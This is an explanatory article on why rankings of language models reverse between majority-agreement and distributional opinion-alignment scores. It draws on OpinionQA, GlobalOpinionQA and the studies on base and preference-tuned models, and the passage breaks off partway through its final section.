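# When language model rankings reverse between majority agreement and distributional opinion scores

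## What do the two scores measure, and how can they disagree?

Language models will answer almost any question, including ones with no correct answer, such as whether the government should do more about inequality or whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend. Two kinds of score compare these answers with people's answers. A majority agreement score checks whether the model's most likely answer is the one most people gave. A distributional score measures how close the model's split between answers is to the split among people, say 60% yes and 40% no. A model can do well on one score and badly on the other, so the two scores sometimes rank models in opposite orders.

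### Base models and preference-tuned models

The models are of two kinds, base models and preference-tuned models. A developer makes a base model by training it on text alone to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A base model has no particular habit of being helpful. Given a survey question, it continues the text the way documents containing survey questions tend to continue. Most developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on judgments, by people or by other AI systems, about which of several answers is better. The result is a preference-tuned model, or tuned model for short, and the chatbots most people use are tuned models. Researchers also use "instruction-tuned", "post-trained" or "human-feedback-tuned", with slightly different meanings, for models that have gone through some or all of this second stage.

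Outsiders can't always tell whether a model is base or tuned. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used vendors' public descriptions to sort nine commercial models into base and tuned, and warned that a model they classed as base might have had some instruction training. Studies avoid this problem when they use openly released pairs, where the developer publishes the same model before and after tuning.

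### Surveys and the human distribution

Multiple-choice opinion surveys suit this kind of comparison because the answers come ready-made. A polling organisation puts the same question, with the same few options, to thousands of people, and counts. The share of people who chose each option is the human distribution for that question. Pollsters usually weight the count, so that a group that seldom answers surveys still carries its proper weight. In symbols, if respondent $h$ has weight $w_h$ and the weights sum to one, the human share for option $i$ of question $q$ is

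$$H_q(i)=\sum_{h\,:\,h\text{ chose }i} w_h .$$

Two collections of such questions appear throughout this literature. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, has 1,498 questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships. It gives the distribution of human answers for the US public and for 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

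GlobalOpinionQA, introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), does the same across countries, using 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Each human distribution comes from one country, so researchers can ask which country's answers a model's answers resemble.

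An opinion distribution describes a particular set of people, and the choice of people can change how accurate a model appears. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct an example in which two groups of equal size answer a yes/no question, with 80% of one group and 20% of the other saying yes. A model that swaps the two groups' distributions matches the overall 50/50 split exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

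The model also needs a distribution over answers, written $M_q(i)$ in the formulas below. Researchers get it from the probabilities the model gives to each answer letter, from many sampled answers, or from percentages the model writes out. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that these methods can give quite different distributions for the same model.

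### Majority agreement

Majority agreement is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is the answer most people chose:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_i M_q(i)=\arg\max_i H_q(i)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and the bracket equals 1 when the two top answers match and 0 otherwise. "Majority" is a loose term because, with four options, only 35% of people might choose the most common answer (the modal answer).

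Majority agreement depends only on whether the model's top option matches the most common human answer. A model that gives that answer 51% of its probability scores the same as one that gives it 100%, however people's answers were split.

### Distributional scores

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the other ideal, a model that is as likely to give each answer as the population is. They argue for comparing whole distributions because both groups of people and models give a spread of answers. The spread matters most when a model stands in for a population, for instance to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. A distributional score measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the population's, and three such scores are in common use.

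Total variation distance is the simplest. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, option by option, and halves the sum:

$$\text{TV}(H_q,M_q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |H_q(i)-M_q(i)| .$$

The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. A distance of 0.15 means that 15 people in every 100 would have to change their answer for the human split to match the model's. A model's overall score is usually the average over all questions, as in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues.

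Total variation treats every wrong answer as equally wrong, which is odd when the answers form a scale. Suppose, as in an example from Santurkar and colleagues, that everyone answers "A great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "Not at all". One model puts all its probability on the next step down, "A fair amount", and another puts it all on "Not at all". Both have a total variation distance of 1 from the human answers, though the first model is closer.

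The Wasserstein distance repairs this by counting how far the shares have to travel. Number the options in order from 1 to $K$. The distance is then the least total movement, in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other, and for ordered options it comes down to comparing running totals:

$$W(H_q,M_q)=\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(H_q(j)-M_q(j)\big)\right| .$$

In the example, the first model is 1 step away and the second is 3. To get a similarity score, Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by $K-1$, the largest possible distance (3 on a four-point scale), and subtract the result from 1. The first model scores about 0.67 and the second scores 0. They leave out "Refused", which has no place on a scale, and put a final hedging option such as "About the same" at the average position of the others.

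The repair works only if the options have an order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) estimates that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets clearly have one. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants a top job in business: having children early, waiting until her career is established, or having none. The dataset codes these as 1, 2 and 3, so the Wasserstein distance treats "none" as twice as far from "early" as "waiting" is, which is hard to defend.

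Jensen–Shannon distance needs no order at all. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory that grows when one distribution gives little probability to something the other considers likely:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)} .$$

On its own this measure is lopsided (swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result) and it becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero to an answer that $P$ includes. The Jensen–Shannon distance gets round both troubles by comparing each distribution with their average, $A_q=\tfrac12(H_q+M_q)$:

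$$\text{JS}(H_q,M_q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(H_q\|A_q)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(M_q\|A_q)} .$$

With logarithms to base 2 it too runs from 0 to 1. Durmus and colleagues report 1 minus this distance as their similarity score. (Without the square root the quantity is the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, and the two are easy to confuse: a divergence of 0.04 is a distance of 0.2.)

These distances can rank the same models differently. Merzlyakova and colleagues had two tuned models answer 158 gender-related OpinionQA questions in free text. Mistral-7B was closer to the human distribution than Llama-3.1-8B by Wasserstein distance (0.249 against 0.272) but further from it by Jensen–Shannon distance (0.508 against 0.475). The 95% intervals, which the team computed by resampling the responses, do not overlap on either measure. Calling a model "distributionally closer" is therefore incomplete without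 naming the distance used.

### Three questions and two models

An invented example shows how majority agreement and a distributional score can disagree. A group of people answers three yes/no questions, splitting 60/40, 55/45 and 95/5 in favor of yes. The first two are split questions and the third is a consensus question. On every question, Model A gives yes a 99% probability and Model B gives it 45%.

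| Question | People (yes/no) | Model A | Model B | Distance of A | Distance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 99/1 | 45/55 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 55/45 | 99/1 | 45/55 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 95/5 | 99/1 | 45/55 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The distances are total variation, which equals the Wasserstein distance when there are only two options. Model A picks the majority answer on all three questions and model B on none, so A leads by the widest possible margin on majority agreement. But B has the smaller average distance, so this is a ranking reversal.

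B's win is narrow, though, and depends on the questions. If we add a second question on which 95% of people agree, the averages become 0.23 for A and 0.31 for B, which puts A ahead without any change to either model. With figures like these, B wins only if split questions make up more than about 61% of the set, so whoever chooses the questions can unintentionally decide the winner.

The two scores can disagree because a model that favours the wrong answer to a question can still be closer to the distribution of people's answers than a model that favours the right one. Let $p$ be the share of people who give the majority answer to a yes/no question. A model that puts all its probability on that answer has a total variation distance of $1-p$ from the distribution of people's answers, which is large when people are divided and small when they agree. A model that favours the minority answer gives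 the majority answer a probability of at most 0.5, so its distance is at least $p-0.5$, which is 0.05 on a 55/45 question and 0.45 on a 95/5 one. This minimum is smaller than $1-p$ only if $p$ is below 0.75. The model with the wrong top answer therefore can, and often will, have the smaller distance when fewer than three-quarters of people agree, but it cannot when more than three-quarters do.

The choice of distance also changes the margin. B wins the original three questions more clearly by Jensen–Shannon distance, 0.23 against 0.35, because that measure heavily penalizes assigning 1% to an answer that 40% of people chose. On the four-question version, A leads slightly, 0.29 against 0.30.

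A program that gives every option an equal share, known as the uniform baseline, would average 0.20 in total variation on the three questions, which beats both models. A distributional score that fails to beat this baseline is poor evidence that the model has captured anything about opinion.

Real models can resemble A and B. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models to pick one of 30 whole numbers. The base version of Gemma-3-4B gave its most likely number a probability of 0.178, while the tuned version gave its most likely number 0.993. Some base models were close to uniform, with OLMo-2-7B at a total variation distance of only 0.063. Tuning increased this distance for all 15 models, by between 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.831 for Gemma. Picking a number isn't a matter of opinion, so these results only concern the shape of the answers, but tuning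 can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer even when there is no opinion to agree with.

### What counts as a documented reversal

An invented example proves that a reversal is possible. To document a real one, a study has to compute both scores for the same models, using the same questions, distribution of human answers and method of reading out the models' answers, and find that the two scores rank the models in opposite orders.

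Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, compared the two scores early on, using a task from outside opinion research. They collected 100 judgments for each of several thousand items on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then scored nine text classifiers on how often they matched the majority judgment and how close they came to the full distribution of judgments. On one of the sets, RoBERTa-large matched the majority on 63.5% of items and BERT-base on 55.9%, but BERT-base had the smaller Jensen–Shannon distance, 0.3055 against 0.3112. This is a reversal by the definition above, but a slight one, and guessing equal probabilities for the three labels did better than both models, at 0.3023.

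The same results include a reversal that depends on which distance is used. On another set, the small model DistilBERT had the lowest majority accuracy of the nine models and the best Kullback–Leibler score, but it ranked last on Jensen–Shannon distance too.

*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) criticises "accuracy", which resembles majority agreement but measures whether a model matches one particular person's answer. The paper shows that accuracy can rank a bad model above a flawless one. If the person held a minority view, a model that puts all its probability on that view gets the point, and a model that reproduces the true distribution gets none. Majority agreement avoids this problem because a model with exactly the human distribution also has the human modal answer, so a one-answer model can tie with it but never beat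 it. Majority agreement and a distributional score can therefore rank two models in opposite orders only if both are imperfect, as every model tested so far has been.

Many studies cannot show whether the two scores rank models differently, because they report only one score or test only one model. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 Pew questions and found the base models closer to people when each model answered as an individual respondent. But they computed only total variation and Wasserstein distance, so their results don't show which version more often gives the modal answer the highest probability. Another team's majority scores could not fill this gap, since a different mix of questions can be enough to change which model scores better. Durmus and colleagues tested a single model, so their results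 can rank countries but not models. Santurkar and colleagues come closer to the needed comparison. They compared models with both the actual and the modal views of political groups, and report that the two perspectives can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

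## What did OpinionQA find when models were compared both ways?

Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of text-davinci-003, a tuned model from OpenAI, matched the spread of American opinion worse than those of older base models did. However, the model looked like a close match when compared with the most popular answer in certain political groups. The evidence for the first finding is much firmer than for the second.

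### How the test worked

The 1,498 questions came from 15 Pew polls run between 2017 and 2021, each with about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. The 60 demographic groups are based on 12 traits of those respondents, such as age, income, religion and party.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The four base models were OpenAI's ada and davinci (the smallest and largest versions of GPT-3, with 350 million and 175 billion parameters) and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The five tuned models were AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and four OpenAI models whose names begin with "text-".

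The team gave each model only the survey question and its lettered options. They then recorded the probability that each letter would be the next token, dropped "Refused", and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In one example, they also told text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat and asked it how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model's log probabilities for the four substantive options were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating and rescaling these gives about 55% for "A great deal", 45% for "A fair amount" and almost 0% for the other two.

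The companies' services returned only the most likely tokens, up to 100 from OpenAI and 10 from AI21. When an option was missing from that list, the team assigned it the highest probability it could have had, so the probabilities for the least likely answers may be slightly too high.

The score is the Wasserstein similarity from the previous section, averaged over questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, call it the standard metric in the field.

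### Base models were closer to the spread of opinion

The table gives each model's similarity to the US public when the team shuffled the order of the options. Shuffling did not change the overall pattern. The last column is the average probability each model gave to "Refused" before the team removed that option.

| Model | Kind | Similarity to US public | Probability on "Refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
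| ada | base | 0.814 | 17.1% |
| j1-grande | base | 0.809 | 21.2% |
| j1-jumbo | base | 0.805 | 13.2% |
| davinci | base | 0.804 | 13.7% |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | tuned | 0.801 | 13.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | 0.710 | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned | 0.682 | 2.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | tuned | 0.666 | 1.8% |
| text-ada-001 | tuned | 0.656 | 16.4% |

All four base models score higher than all five tuned ones, but almost all of the gap comes from OpenAI's tuned models. AI21's tuned model trails the base models by only about 0.01, and when the options are in Pew's own order, it beats davinci for every ideological group. In another check, the team put an instruction and a sample question before each of 500 contentious questions. AI21's tuned model then scored highest of the nine, at 0.853, compared with 0.852 for davinci and 0.684 for text-davinci-003.

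It's also hard to say how much of OpenAI's gap comes from tuning, because davinci is not the untuned version of text-davinci-003. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. Among models with both scores in the paper, the closest to a before-and-after pair is j1-grande and j1-grande-v2-beta, where the drop is 0.008. But j1-grande, the supposed base model, may have had some instruction training.

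For comparison, the team scored each of the 60 groups against the whole public in the same way. Every group was closer to the public than any model was, though each had a slight advantage because it is part of the public. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

It is also odd that, of the models, the smallest comes first: ada, with 350 million parameters. This fits the objection that base models score well because they spread their answers evenly across the options.

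The refusal column shows a different pattern from the similarity column. About 1.5% of the human answers were refusals. Three of OpenAI's tuned models were close to that rate, while the base models put between 13% and 21% of their probability on refusing. The similarity score leaves out "Refused", so it misses that most of OpenAI's tuned models were much closer to the survey's respondents in how often they refused.

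### Even liberals were closer to the base model

Commentators often note that tuned models lean left. OpinionQA's scores for five ideological groups, which use Pew's original option order, support this in a limited sense.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Lead of davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.090 |
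| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.057 |

Among ideological groups, davinci is closest to moderates and text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals, so the tuned model, text-davinci-003, does lean further left. But davinci is closer than text-davinci-003 to every group, including liberals. The results by party are similar. Davinci scores 0.781 for Democrats and 0.769 for Republicans, while text-davinci-003 scores 0.718 and 0.679. The gap between the models is smallest on the left.

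Education shows a similar shift. Of the six education levels, davinci is closest to people who did not finish high school (0.801) and furthest from postgraduates (0.775). text-davinci-003 is closer to postgraduates (0.716) than to people who did not finish high school (0.684).

Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's tuned models favor the views of groups resembling the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's published method for this kind of tuning. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The researchers do not claim that the raters caused this pattern, because OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

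The lean also varies by subject. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 come closest to conservatives on religion, for instance.

### The modal test

Although text-davinci-003 leans toward liberals, it matches them poorly. Santurkar and colleagues found that it typically gave more than 0.99 probability to a single option, though the gun question above, with its 55/45 split, is an exception. People rarely agree that much, even within one party. The model might therefore have been giving some group's most common answer, in which case its low score would reflect a lack of variety in its answers more than unfamiliar opinions.

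To test this, the team built a "modal" version of each group's opinions by temperature scaling, a standard way of making a probability distribution sharper or flatter. It raises each share to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$H_q^{(T)}(i)=\frac{H_q(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j H_q(j)^{1/T}} .$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and lower values increase the largest share. The team used $T=0.001$, which raises every share to the thousandth power. If 41% of a group chose one answer and 40% chose another, the scaled ratio between them is about 50 billion to one, so in effect the whole group gives its most common answer.

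Santurkar and colleagues then compared each model with the actual and modal opinions of each ideological group on contentious topics. The answers of text-davinci-003 seemed to converge on the modal views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave President Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. No other model behaved quite like this. They describe the result as close to a caricature of the groups, and note that the model would appear "highly representative of Democrats" if judged by modal opinions alone.

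This is sometimes as far as retellings go, and it is tempting to conclude that text-davinci-003 won on majority agreement and lost on the distributional score. The study doesn't establish that, because the modal test is not majority agreement. Once the human side is a single answer $m$, the Wasserstein distance is just the model's average number of steps away from that answer, and the score becomes

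$$1-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_i M_q(i)\,|i-m| .$$

This measure differs from majority agreement in two ways. First, it gives credit for near misses. On four-step scales, a model that always chose the option next to the modal one would score 0.67 on this measure and zero on majority agreement. Second, any spread in the model's answer distribution lowers the score, even when the model's top answer is right.

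The second difference favors concentrated models. Suppose 70% of a group says yes to a yes/no question, and a concentrated model gives yes a 99% probability while a more diffuse one gives it 60%. Against the group's actual answers, the concentrated model scores 0.71 and the diffuse model 0.90. Against the modal version, they score 0.99 and 0.60, which reverses their order. Majority agreement scores them the same because yes is the top answer for both. A model could therefore score much higher than its rivals on the modal test without ranking the popular answer first any more often.

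Santurkar and colleagues also published the modal comparison only as a chart, without the underlying values, in both the conference paper and the longer version. In the appendices, they give the temperature and say the results are fairly robust to its choice, but they include no table of modal scores and no count of how often each model's top answer was the popular one. By the previous section's definition of a ranking reversal, OpinionQA is not a documented case, because it gives numbers for one ranking but only a chart for something close to the other. It does show that one model's apparent fit to a group changed sharply when the researchers replaced the group's actual answers with its most common ones.

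### Steering helped, but the gaps stayed

A natural response is to ask the model to speak for a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues tried this for 22 groups on the 500 contentious questions, using three kinds of prompt. One gave the group label as the answer to an earlier survey question, one put it in a short self-description, and one told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group. For each question they kept whichever prompt brought the model closest to the group. This favors the model, since someone simulating a group whose opinions are unknown could not tell which prompt worked best.

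Even so, the gains were modest. Every model except ada improved, usually by a similar amount for all groups, so the groups a model had matched poorly stayed behind. After steering, the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals, 0.755 for moderates and 0.748 for conservatives. The base model davinci was still closer to all three groups, at 0.828, 0.860 and 0.845.

Of the nine models, AI21's tuned model had the best score for moderates (0.870) and for people in the South (0.879), and text-davinci-002, also tuned, had the best for atheists (0.817, against 0.807 for davinci). This is further evidence that text-davinci-003 is not typical of all tuned models.

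Later work on steering found partly similar results. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared a model's answers with those of several groups, using Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation for unordered ones, which avoids the problem OpinionQA's score has with unordered answers. Telling the model which group to imitate brought its answers closer to those of every group except liberals, plausibly because it already leaned liberal and the instruction had little to add.

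### A probe, with a warning attached

Santurkar and colleagues asked readers to treat the dataset as a probe of whose opinions a model resembles, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They deliberately use "alignment" in a relative sense, to mean closeness to a named group of people, so a higher score is not automatically better. A model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would reproduce its prejudices too, and one set of answers cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Steering is also risky, since a model that readily takes on each user's politics could deepen polarization.

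The measurement is also limited because the surveys cover only the United States and Pew's panel has had past problems with respondents giving socially acceptable answers. In 2023, it was still unclear whether a lean in multiple-choice answers also appears in ordinary conversation.

### Results on newer models

The nine models are now long out of date, and the later evidence covers pieces of the original result.

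In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, a later tuned model from OpenAI, to answer 498 of the contentious questions as members of various groups. Instead of reporting a distance, they tested whether the model's answers and the group's could have come from the same distribution. They pooled the two sets of answers, reassigned them at random many times, and checked how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the observed one. For every group, the test rejected a match on at least 75% of the questions. The model failed for about 35% of groups on the questions with the most agreement, and for nearly all groups on the most divided questions.

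One would expect this pattern from a concentrated model. However, this kind of test shows only that two distributions differ, and with enough answers it will detect even a small difference.

The 2023 study mostly lacked matched pairs of base and tuned models, but Grief-Albert and colleagues tested such pairs from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Their questions came from one of OpinionQA's 15 polls, on economic inequality. The models answered in free text, and a second model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The base models kept their advantage in every pair, both for the public as a whole and for each of six groups, even though the team had increased the tuned models' randomness to encourage variety.

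Because every question had four options, dividing the Wasserstein distances by 3 puts them on OpinionQA's scale. In the largest pair, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the base version scores about 0.87 against the whole public and the tuned version 0.78. Among very liberal respondents the scores are 0.84 and 0.80, so the base model is again closer, even to a group the tuned model might be expected to suit. The team also read answers from first-token probabilities, much as OpinionQA did, for Qwen3 models of several sizes, and the base versions were ahead at every size. When the models state percentages instead, the tuned versions mostly do better. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studies this difference between readout methods.

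Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the models placed the six groups. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. The tuned models exaggerated them to about twice their real size, a numerical counterpart to the caricature that Santurkar and colleagues had described three years earlier.

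## Do base models know how opinion is spread, or do they just answer evenly?

When a question divides people, a model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers is never far from the human distribution. Base models could therefore lead on OpinionQA by spreading their probability widely, without any information about opinion. The evidence suggests that most of their lead comes from this, although larger base models can also predict to some extent which answers are popular.

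### The lead in matched pairs

Sorensen and colleagues argued for distributional comparisons and ran one on base models and their tuned versions. They used 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions and the Machine Personality Inventory, a set of 120 statements such as "Make friends easily" that people rate from very accurate to very inaccurate. Each prompt opened with three sample questions and randomly chosen answers, so that a base model would reply with a letter. They repeated this five times and averaged the next-token probabilities.

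The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from the human distribution, first for the base model and then for the tuned one.

| Base → tuned | Japan | US | Germany | Personality inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
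| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The base model was closer to the human answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the OpenAI pair on the personality inventory, and Sorensen and colleagues urge caution there because outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI built GPT-3.5 Turbo on davinci-002. No model was close in absolute terms. Every model was further from both the American and the Japanese answers than those answers are from each other, which is 0.26 on the same measure.

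*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning can also reduce the match in newer families (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1). The 2024 experiment had no majority agreement score, so it can't show a ranking reversal. It also had no uniform baseline, but it included a control that partly serves the same purpose.

### What shuffling the answers shows

The control concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

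$$\text{Ent}(P)=-\sum_i P(i)\log P(i) .$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has an equal share. On average, the base models had about twice the entropy of the tuned ones, and people were in between. On the GlobalOpinionQA questions, the US public averaged 0.99, the base models 1.19 to 1.40, and the tuned models 0.51 to 0.81, apart from Alpaca at 1.15. So the base models spread their answers more evenly than the public did, and nearly all the tuned models concentrated theirs more.

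A model ends up further from the public by concentrating on an unpopular answer than by spreading its answers too evenly, which never puts it very far away. The tuned Gemma's entropy (0.81) was closer to the public's than the base Gemma's (1.40), yet its distance from the public was much larger (0.52 against 0.36). In all 24 comparisons, the model with the higher entropy was closer to the public. The tuned model was closer only for the OpenAI pair on the personality inventory, which is also the only case where it had the higher entropy (0.90 against 0.82).

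To see how much entropy alone could explain, Sorensen and colleagues shuffled each model's shares among the options at random. A model that gave 60% to "agree", 30% to "neutral" and 10% to "disagree" might give those options 10%, 60% and 30% after shuffling. Shuffling keeps the entropy the same but removes any knowledge of which answer is popular. The next table shows how much closer the base model was to the US public than its tuned version was, before and after shuffling.

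| Base → tuned | Lead of base model | Lead after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.09 |

If the base models led because they predicted better which answers were popular, shuffling should have shrunk their lead. It didn't for the US, and no lead shrank by more than 0.02 for Japan or Germany.

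The base models weren't just answering evenly, because shuffling moved them 0.07 to 0.14 further from the US public and would not have moved a perfectly even model at all. Shuffling moved the tuned models by 0.09 to 0.17, so there is no sign that the base models knew more about which answers were popular. The larger shift doesn't prove that the tuned models knew more either, since shuffling can move a concentrated model further. Sorensen and colleagues cautiously conclude that entropy accounts for some of the similarity and that there may also be some real resemblance.

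The results are less clear on the personality inventory. Llama 2 13B scored 0.42 with or without shuffling, and davinci-002 was closer to people after its answers were shuffled (0.55) than before (0.60).

A model might know which questions divide people and spread its answers more on those. Shuffling can't remove this kind of knowledge, because it leaves the entropy of each answer distribution unchanged. It therefore can't distinguish this model from one that spreads its answers about equally on every question.

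### Base models spread their answers on every question

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tests this with 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions ask for facts about a person, such as sex, income or health insurance. They suit this test because people's answers split much more evenly on some questions than on others. Answers about sex are close to 50/50, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked about giving birth in the past 12 months. A model that knew the population should spread its answers on the first question and concentrate them on "No" for the second.

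The team gave the questions to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters and read their answers from token probabilities, as in OpinionQA. The entropy of a model's answers varied little from question to question. It varied much more between models and tended to rise with model size.

Much of this came from a marked tendency in all of the models to pick the option labeled "A", whatever the question. The tendency was strongest in small models. One possible reason is that "A" is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, the team relabeled option "B" as "I", another common first word, and the small models switched to picking "I". Depending on the order of the options on the sex question, GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

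To remove such habits, the team asked each question with the options in every possible order, up to 5,000 orders (50 for OpenAI's models), and averaged the results. Suppose a model always gives "A" 70%, whatever the question. It gives yes 70% when yes is listed first and 30% when it is listed second, so the average is 50%. A real preference still shows in the average. If a model gives yes 80% when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second, the average is 60%.

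After this adjustment, the base models' answers were almost perfectly even on all 25 questions, whatever the model's size. On this survey, at least, their answers did not reflect which questions people agree on.

The tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, but tuning did not reliably bring them closer to the census figures. It seemed to help only for models of roughly 70 billion parameters and above. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

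### Why some groups look well represented

A model that answers evenly also produces misleading comparisons between groups. If a model answers every yes/no question 50/50, and one group splits 55/45 on a question while another splits 80/20, the model's total variation distance is 0.05 from the first group and 0.30 from the second. It appears to represent the first group much better, though its answers contain no information about either. It would also be 0.05 from a group that split 45/55, with the opposite majority.

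For the Kullback–Leibler divergence this can be written exactly. If $U_q$ is the even split over $K$ options, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(H_q\,\|\,U_q)=\log_2 K-\text{Ent}(H_q) ,$$

with the entropy also in base 2. The number of options is the same for every group, so ranking groups by how close they are to this model is the same as ranking them by how evenly they answer.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Across the 50 US states in the census data, the more evenly a state's residents answered, the closer the models appeared to be to them. The same was true across the demographic groups in OpinionQA and about 60 countries in GlobalOpinionQA. For those two datasets, they used the original studies' similarity scores, so the pattern isn't an artifact of a new measure.

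On the Pew surveys, the closeness of Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models to a group did not follow the evenness of that group's answers until the team averaged over option orders. All three models are tuned, and their pretraining used the most computing power of any models in that test.

Santurkar and colleagues reported in OpinionQA that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and that the models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Within the income, ideology and religion categories, the well-represented groups are those whose answers are closest to an even split. Widowed people and those over 65 are the furthest from an even split within the marital status and age categories. A program that split its answers evenly would produce the same pattern, so these findings are weak evidence about whose writing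 the models learned from.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the tuned models' shift toward liberal and educated groups could also be an artifact of the order of the options. But to limit costs, they ran the Pew surveys only on models with public weights, so they didn't retest text-davinci-003, the model with the clearest shift.

Later evidence also suggests that tuned models' answers don't simply become even when averaged over different prompts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the placement of the persona, then pooled the answers of two tuned Qwen models. The pooled answers moved toward the distribution each model gave when asked directly what share of people would choose each option. For Qwen3-8B, the total variation distance between its answers and that distribution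 fell from 0.507 to 0.291, while the distance from an even split was 0.360. So these tuned models held some information about opinion, which a fixed prompt had partly hidden.

### How much of the lead is left

These models were closer to an even split than to people, but such a model can still match people better than an even split does. Suppose people split 80/20 and a model answers 60/40. The model is 0.10 from an even split and 0.20 from the people, but an even split is 0.30 from the people, so the model still beats the uniform baseline.

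*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly. It scores four base models on about 500 OpinionQA questions for 22 demographic groups, using the three kinds of steering prompt from the original study. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance. An even split scores 0.178, and resampling the human respondents gives 0.031, which is about as close as any model could be expected to get.

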